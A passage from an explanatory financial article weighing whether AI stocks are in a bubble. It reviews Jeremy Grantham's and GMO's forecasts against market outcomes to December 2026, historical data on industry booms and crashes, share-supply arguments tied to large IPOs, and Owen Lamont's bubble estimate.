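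These sums overstate spending on AI to the extent that they include warehouses and ordinary computing. The revenue to compare them with is also hard to measure. AI brings in money through cloud services and advertising as well as chatbots, and adding OpenAI's sales to the cloud companies' would count some of the same dollars twice, since OpenAI spends much of its income on computing.

AI companies do not yet have unused capacity, as the fibre builders did. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. But part of that demand depends on continued funding from investors. OpenAI forecast a loss of $17 billion for 2026, and some of its suppliers are also its backers. Microsoft owns 27% of it, and Nvidia committed $100 billion to it in 2025. Chancellor compares such deals to the late 1990s, when the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lent customers the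 money to buy their products. The two companies reported the sales immediately and took the losses when the customers defaulted.

### Do profits protect the AI leaders?

Many companies in the internet boom had never made a profit, whereas the companies that led the market in 2023 were among the most profitable in the world and could pay for AI out of their own earnings. When Benz raised this difference in the 2024 interview, Grantham said that there were probably quite a few weak AI companies too. His main point was that "the very nature of quality is monopoly", meaning that a company earns high, stable returns only where others cannot easily compete with it. He wondered whether governments would keep allowing such monopolies.

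This leaves open whether a high-quality company's shares can crash. His later argument about the seven monopolies comes closer to answering that, because their profits would offer little protection if AI destroyed the monopolies that produced them. The railways are a better precedent for this than the internet, since the established British railways were also profitable companies with local monopolies when the mania began. Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, was profitable in 2000 as well, and by Chancellor's account its shares took 25 years to regain their peak.

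The four big spenders also have less cash to spare. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital investment, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The strain appears later in reported profits, because a chipmaker counts a sale as income immediately while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Heavy investment therefore raises the combined profits of chipmaker and buyer for as long as it keeps growing.

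Profits make bankruptcy much less likely. A crash in AI shares could therefore be more like Cisco's, in which shareholders lost heavily but the company survived, than like WorldCom's, which ended in bankruptcy.

### How often sharp booms end in crashes

Chancellor's ten features come from manias that are famous because they ended badly, so they can show that AI resembles past disasters but not how many similar booms turned out well. The link between important technologies and bubbles also rests on selected cases. The shipping container transformed world trade without a famous stock market mania, and Chancellor describes an 1880 bubble in arc lamps, which turned out to be uneconomic.

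In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You avoided this problem by collecting every boom that met a fixed rule, whether or not a crash followed. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who argues that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. They searched 48 US industries from 1928 to 2012 for cases in which an industry's shares gained at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more at any point in the following two years.

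| US industry booms | Number | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by a crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash within two years | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

Fifty-three percent of the booms crashed. The probability of a crash rose with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. Outside the United States, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 booms, of which 53 crashed.

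These odds are high, but well short of the near-certainty that Grantham sees in history. Software shares met the test in 1978, 1992 and 1999, and crashed within two years only the last time. The study counts only crashes within two years, which favours the optimists because Grantham gives no deadline for the AI crash. The 40 cases are also not independent, since four of them belong to the internet bubble alone. The Magnificent Seven are spread over several industries, so the study cannot give exact odds for them.

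The returns show why it is hard to profit from correctly identifying a bubble. Average returns after a boom were about the same as the market's, so an investor who sold every booming industry would have missed gains about as large as the losses he avoided. Even in the 21 booms that crashed, prices rose another 30% over six months, on average, before they peaked.

Other results are more favourable to Grantham. When an industry crashed, the whole US market lost an average of 13% over the two years, which fits his prediction that a fall in AI shares would help to end the wider bubble. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the US booms that survived from those that crashed, so AI's rapid revenue growth is less reassuring than it appears.

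Several other features did help to predict crashes: rising volatility, accelerating price rises, newer companies outperforming older ones, and heavy issuance of new shares. The last was largely missing from AI at the start of 2026. AI start-ups had raised more than $200 billion in 2025, but from private investors. By July, SpaceX had published a prospectus in which 90% of the projected revenue seemed to Grantham to relate to AI. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, his GMO colleagues Inker and Pease (2026) ask whether a growing supply of shares could end the boom even if demand for AI holds up.

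## What happened to the forecasts, up to December 2026

Grantham correctly predicted a pause in the market's decline, but the decline didn't resume afterwards as he expected. The S&P 500 rose 16% between 30 September 2022 and the end of April 2023, the period in which he expected strong returns based on the presidential cycle. The index's lowest close after his letter of 24 January 2023 was 3,856, on 13 March, just after Silicon Valley Bank failed. That was a fifth above the trend value he had calculated, 3,200.

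| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls to about 3,200 | January 2023 | End of 2023 | Ended the year at 4,770 |
| 3-to-1 odds that it reaches trend and dips below | January 2023 | End of 2024 | Lowest close in 2024 was 4,689; ended the year at 5,882 |
| Recession begins in 6 to 12 months | January 2023 | January 2024 | No recession |
| 70% chance that the superbubble is deflating as usual | June 2023 | None | Index rose from 4,450 and has not closed below 4,117 since |
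| AI supports the market for another couple of quarters | July 2023 | About the end of 2023 | Index rose another 23% in 2024 |
| Mild recession, poor profits, tough year for shares | Early 2024 | End of 2024 | No recession; profits up about 10%; index up 23% |

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, found none in 2023 or 2024. The yield curve, which by Grantham's count had predicted eight recessions in 50 years without a false alarm, was wrong this time.

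A forecaster who gives odds of 3 to 1 should be wrong a quarter of the time, so one missed deadline does not show that the odds were bad. The size of the miss is harder to excuse. If the trend value grew 5% a year, to allow for inflation and modest real growth, it was about 3,360 at the end of 2024, and the index was 75% above it. Most of the other failures in the table follow from Grantham's mistake of expecting a recession when the economy kept growing, so they are weaker evidence against him than the same number of independent errors would be.

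The forecasts without a deadline have not failed in the same sense. Grantham's June 2023 guess that the bubble had "a year or two" to lose air comes closest to failing, since the S&P 500 rose in both years. His March 2024 prediction that the AI bubble would "at least temporarily deflate" arguably came true in early 2025. The Magnificent Seven lost more than a quarter of their value between December 2024 and 8 April 2025, and the S&P 500 fell 19% from its February peak, largely because of new US tariffs. But he had expected such a deflation to help end the original bubble, and by late June the S&P 500 was at a record high.

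### How much of the rise came from profits

JPMorgan's analysts argued in March 2024 that the Magnificent Seven were undervalued. If profits justified the prices, the index should have risen because companies earned more, not because investors paid more for each dollar of earnings.

The Shiller P/E can be used to separate changes in valuation from changes in earnings, since the index equals the ratio multiplied by ten-year average earnings in today's money. On 1 March 2024 the S&P 500 closed at 5,137 and the ratio was 34, so average earnings were about 151 index points. By January 2026 the index was at about 6,950 and the ratio was 40, according to Chancellor's half of *Valuing AI*, so average earnings were about 174 points.

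- The index rose 35%.
- Average earnings rose 15%, of which inflation accounts for about 5 percentage points.
- The ratio rose 18%.

If the ratio had stayed at 34, the index would have reached about 5,900. Higher earnings therefore account for about 780 points of the rise, and the higher valuation accounts for the remaining 1,030 or so, a little over half.

The result depends on the measure of earnings. A ten-year average responds slowly to a boom, because two good years replace only two of the ten. Profits measured over just the latest year rose by about a quarter between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. By that measure, earnings growth accounts for about 70% of the rise. Nvidia provides the strongest support for JPMorgan's view, since its annual profit roughly quadrupled over the period while its share price slightly more than doubled.

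Economists average the earnings because profits in a boom are a poor guide to profits afterwards, so the disagreement is about whether AI profits will last. In his half of *Valuing AI*, Grantham uses figures to support his old point that investors expect current conditions to last. In December 1974 they paid only 7.5 times depressed earnings, even though profits had always recovered from recessions fairly quickly. They paid 21 times excellent earnings in October 1929 and 35 times record earnings in March 2000. He thinks investors are again making the mistake of paying a high multiple of unusually high earnings.

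Some recent profits also depend directly on AI valuations. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69 billion of non-operating income, mostly paper gains on investments, which added about 12% to the S&P 500's total earnings. These gains would turn into losses if AI companies fell in value. The S&P 500 rose only about 5% between January and early December 2026, more slowly than profits, so the Shiller P/E has probably fallen slightly below 40.

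### How Grantham revised his account

In *Valuing AI*, published on 28 January 2026, Grantham conceded that the market's failure to return to trend since 2021 was "unlike every bubble before it", but did not treat it as the first exception to his rule. He wrote, "Sooner or later, the bubble will burst," but gave no date or price level.

He also changed the order in which he expected events to happen. In January 2023 he had expected a recession to bring down the market. Now he expected investors to lose confidence first, and the collapse of the AI bubble to cause "a major stumble for the economy", a plunge in profits and a severe fall in valuations. This change makes sense after three years in which no recession came and AI spending became a much larger part of the economy, but it removes the one event that investors could have watched for.

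Grantham wrote that the usual signs of a major top were "not yet evident". He listed these as a collapse in the most speculative shares, much better performance by high-quality companies and, usually, a slower rise in the broad market. By his account, the same signs preceded the fall of 2022. The market then rose well above its old peak, so the signs are not a reliable guide to how far a market will fall.

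Chancellor went a little further in the same paper, with a "hunch" that the investment boom might be near its end. The boom continued, and the four biggest spenders then raised their spending plans for 2026.

In May Grantham still declined to give a full warning. Fortune (2026) contrasted his caution with his letter of July 2008, which began "Abandon ship". In June he called AI the largest bubble in history and said it could break within days or within years. That timing is so broad that no movement in share prices over the next few years could contradict it.

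Grantham's trend value, extended at 5% a year, would be about 3,700 at the end of 2026. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, 97% above that level, which is a wider gap than either of his estimates for the 2021 peak. A return to trend would now mean a fall of about 49%.

### GMO's argument about the supply of shares

In GMO's letter for the third quarter of 2026, Inker and Pease offered a more specific trigger, the growing supply of shares. Inker had made an early version of the argument before the listings began. Oninvest quotes his prediction that at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would go public in 2026 and put pressure on the US market later in the year.

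For decades, US companies have bought back more shares than they issued, reducing the supply by about 1% a year. A large private company adds to the supply when it lists, though it sells only a small part of itself at first. In June, SpaceX set out to raise $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Grantham. Lock-up agreements temporarily prevent employees and early investors from selling. As these agreements expire, holders can sell shares worth many times the original offering, and most buyers must sell something else to pay for them.

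In a podcast about the letter, Inker estimated that the three companies could add shares worth 6% to 7.5% of the US market's value in about 12 months, 龙 reports in *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*. SpaceX alone accounts for some $2 trillion. New supply was between 2.5% and 4% of the market in 1999 and 2000, and no year had exceeded 4%. Historically, each extra 1% of new supply went with a market return about 4 percentage points below normal, so 6% would mean a return 24 points below normal. That matches Inker's figure of an 18% fall if a normal year brings a gain of 6%.

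This calculation extends the historical pattern well beyond the range of the data, since no past year reached 6%. The pattern also doesn't prove that new shares cause poor returns, because companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high, and high prices lead to poor returns anyway. Ma (2026), in *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now*, quotes a more optimistic view, that companies tend to issue shares when demand for them is strong and earnings are healthy. The full 6% also requires OpenAI and Anthropic to list on schedule.

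Accounts of GMO's timetable differ. According to 龙, the letter predicts that the supply of shares will burst the bubble within 12 to 18 months, which would be by about April 2028. International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026) reports an estimated fall of 15% to 20% over 30 months, depending on how quickly shareholders sell. Both versions are far easier to check than anything Grantham has said since 2023, and much milder. A fall of 18% from the December level would leave the S&P 500 near 6,000, well above its level when Grantham wrote about a bubble within a bubble.

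Inker's worse scenario adds a surplus of computing power. He estimates that AI companies use about half of their computing power to train new models. If they decided they had overspent on training and cut its share to 10%, the capacity available for everything else would rise by 80% without any new data centres. Customers would then stop paying for older chips, which use more electricity for the same work. Inker thinks specialised companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, could default on their debts, while Microsoft would survive with poor returns. In that case he expects the market to fall 35% to 50%, and only a fall at the larger end of that range would take it back to Grantham's trend. He said this was a possibility that should not surprise anyone, and not a firm prediction.

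### Lamont's estimate

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, reached a similar conclusion from similar evidence. He looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising, inflows of new money and heavy issuance of shares. In January 2026 he found only three of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We're not in a bubble yet'*). By November he had found the fourth, and he put the chance that the US market was already in an AI bubble at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*). That figure is not the chance of a crash, and Lamont said the market was "not absurdly overvalued".

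By Lamont's count, US companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November, after buying back a net $69 billion the year before. But SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of that, because he counts it at its full market value although most of its shares have not changed hands. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so all other companies together must have bought back about $84 billion net. That pattern fits a need for money to build data centres at least as well as it fits a general belief among executives that their shares are too expensive. Lamont said he was unsure which explanation was right, and that it could be both.

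Federal Reserve data show the same reversal without that problem. US non-financial businesses issued shares at a net annual rate of $613 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, after buying back a net $603 billion in 2023. The swing of $1.2 trillion a year is roughly 1.6% of the US market's value.

### The market in late 2026

US shares peaked in early October and then fell. On 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). For the S&P 500, any loss above 1% would have been enough, because it had not lost more than that in any November in between. Professional investors were becoming nervous about technology in particular. In Bank of America's November survey, the share of fund managers holding more technology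 than their benchmarks, minus the share holding less, dropped from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly fall since 2006.

The selling resumed on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and Nvidia 7.8%, while Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The decline was narrow, with more companies in the index up than down an hour before the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

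Some of the signs that Grantham found missing in January have begun to appear. CoreWeave fell 12% that afternoon, and its bonds had already dropped below 80% of face value in October. The S&P 500 had gained about 7% since the start of the year, after gains of 24%, 23% and 16% in the previous three years. But in 2021 the riskiest shares sank while the largest companies kept rising, whereas this time Nvidia, one of the largest, was leading the market down. The economy was not in recession either. Unemployment was 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

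### What it cost to leave early

An investor who sold US shares on the day of the January 2023 letter missed a rise of 82% by 4 December 2026. With dividends, $100 left in the S&P 500 became about $191, while $100 in short-term US government debt became about $119. The index would have to fall about 38%, to roughly 4,550, for the seller to catch up. If it fell to a trend value of 3,700, the shareholder would have about $97, and selling would have been the better choice. But a 25% fall from the December level, as large as that of 2022, would leave the shareholder well ahead.

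Grantham replies that valuation predicts returns over a decade, not over a year or two. GMO's best example is its January 2000 forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next ten years. The index lost 3.5% a year. This is strong evidence that such forecasts can work, though it is a single case and GMO chose it. A ten-year test of the January 2023 warning will end in 2033.

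Waiting is also expensive for an investment firm. During the internet bubble, GMO's assets shrank from $30 billion to $20 billion while competitors of the same size grew to $50 billion, according to 金融界. Many clients left, and none of those who left at the top came back. GMO's assets later grew to $165 billion, so it eventually profited from being right.

GMO's advice now depends less on timing. In its November 2025 letter, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), GMO said that AI "certainly looks like a bubble to us" but addressed investors who were unsure. In *Some Bubbles Are Easy*, excessreturnspod explains that Inker calls AI an "easy bubble" because investors can avoid it and still hold a portfolio that makes sense if it never bursts. He favours shares outside the United States, cheap value shares, natural resource companies and high-quality businesses.

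This advice has done much better than the forecasts. Emerging-market shares lagged at first, with MSCI's emerging-market index returning about 28% from the start of 2023 to May 2025, compared with about 60% for the S&P 500. Then, according to Fortune, GMO's emerging-market fund returned about 70% in the 12 months to May 2026, against roughly 25% for the S&P 500. An investor who earned the index's return in the first period and the fund's in the second would have made about 118%, compared with 100% in US shares. Grantham described the result as a textbook case of cheap assets returning to normal prices, and thought there was more to come.

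AI contributed to those returns too. Inker said the profits of the Korean and Taiwanese companies that benefit from AI had risen tenfold and their share prices sevenfold. GMO sold some of these shares because it doubted the profits would last, and kept others. When AI shares fell on 4 December, Asian markets fell the most in the world, which the Associated Press attributed to their heavier emphasis on AI.
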